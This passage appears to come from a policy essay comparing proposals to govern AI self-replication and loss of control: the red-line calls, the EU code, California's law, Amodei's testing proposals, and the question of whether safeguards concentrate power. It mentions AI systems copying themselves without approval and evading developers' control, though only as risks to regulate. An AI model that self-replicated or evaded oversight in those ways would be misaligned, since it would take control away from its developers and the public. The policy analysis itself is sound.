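In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), a group that includes researchers from the United States and China, took up the scientists' warnings and proposed minimum safeguards in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which gave self-replication as one example of a red line and urged governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. Governments had not done so by early December.

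| | Red-line calls | EU code of practice | Amodei's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Forbid replication without human approval | Developers assess the risk of losing control and set their own limits | Outside tests, with government power to block risky training |
| Whom it covers | Developers in every country that agrees | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market | Frontier developers in the United States |
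| Legal force | None | Voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding law | None |

A red line is easy to understand, and governments could agree on one without settling every other question about AI. But a ban on the ability to self-replicate would already cover some freely available models, which nobody can recall. Governments would also have to decide what counts as approval, since a cloud company might approve each copy separately or give an agent one general permission to add servers. A ban on releasing agents that copy themselves beyond their owner's limits would be easier to enforce.

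The EU code doesn't forbid replication, because it largely lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. It does require them to assess the risk of loss of control, and the AI Act's preamble mentions models that make copies of themselves.

California requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, but only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A loss of control with no decisive event could fall outside that definition.

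In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), opposes a general pause but wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. He also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would allow time for tests, but it is no longer than the delays in disclosing the false police tip and the Medicare breach, so evaluators would have to find problems faster than the companies did.

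Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Amodei's ideas met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Their chances may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders want a bill. But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues for light rules and points out that any law would have to survive a presidential veto. Even if Congress adopted all of Amodei's proposals, they would do little about weights that are already public or a water company whose operators have retired.

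### Would safeguards concentrate power?

Many of these measures would give some people more power over who can use AI. Expensive tests could shut out small companies, and identity checks would give governments a record of who rents computing power. If a few companies or governments had the only powerful AI systems, they could use them to take control away from everyone else.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting AI executives set the pace and notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race. But Karpf supports regulation, and Stanton reports that Amodei also doesn't trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. Karpf and Amodei disagree more about how much influence the companies should have over the rules than about whether to have them.

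One reply is that safeguards can restrict powerful people too. Anthropic recommends that developers of AI that can automate research prevent even their chief executives from bypassing the rules on its use. But Anthropic says it can't commit to all of its industry-wide recommendations alone. Its own chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy usually decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside enforcement would make the restriction more credible.

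Another reply is that open weights spread power less widely than they seem to, because anyone can download a large model but only those with a data centre can run thousands of copies. Even so, open weights give smaller companies and countries an alternative to depending on a few suppliers, and restricting them would remove some of that protection.

The objection is much weaker against manual drills, secure devices and emergency credentials, which give nobody control over other people's AI. Governments could require these first, since they also help against ordinary accidents and criminals. Identity checks and takedowns need more safeguards against abuse. A customer who loses an account should be able to appeal to someone outside the cloud company, and police should need a judge's approval before they delete software from private computers.
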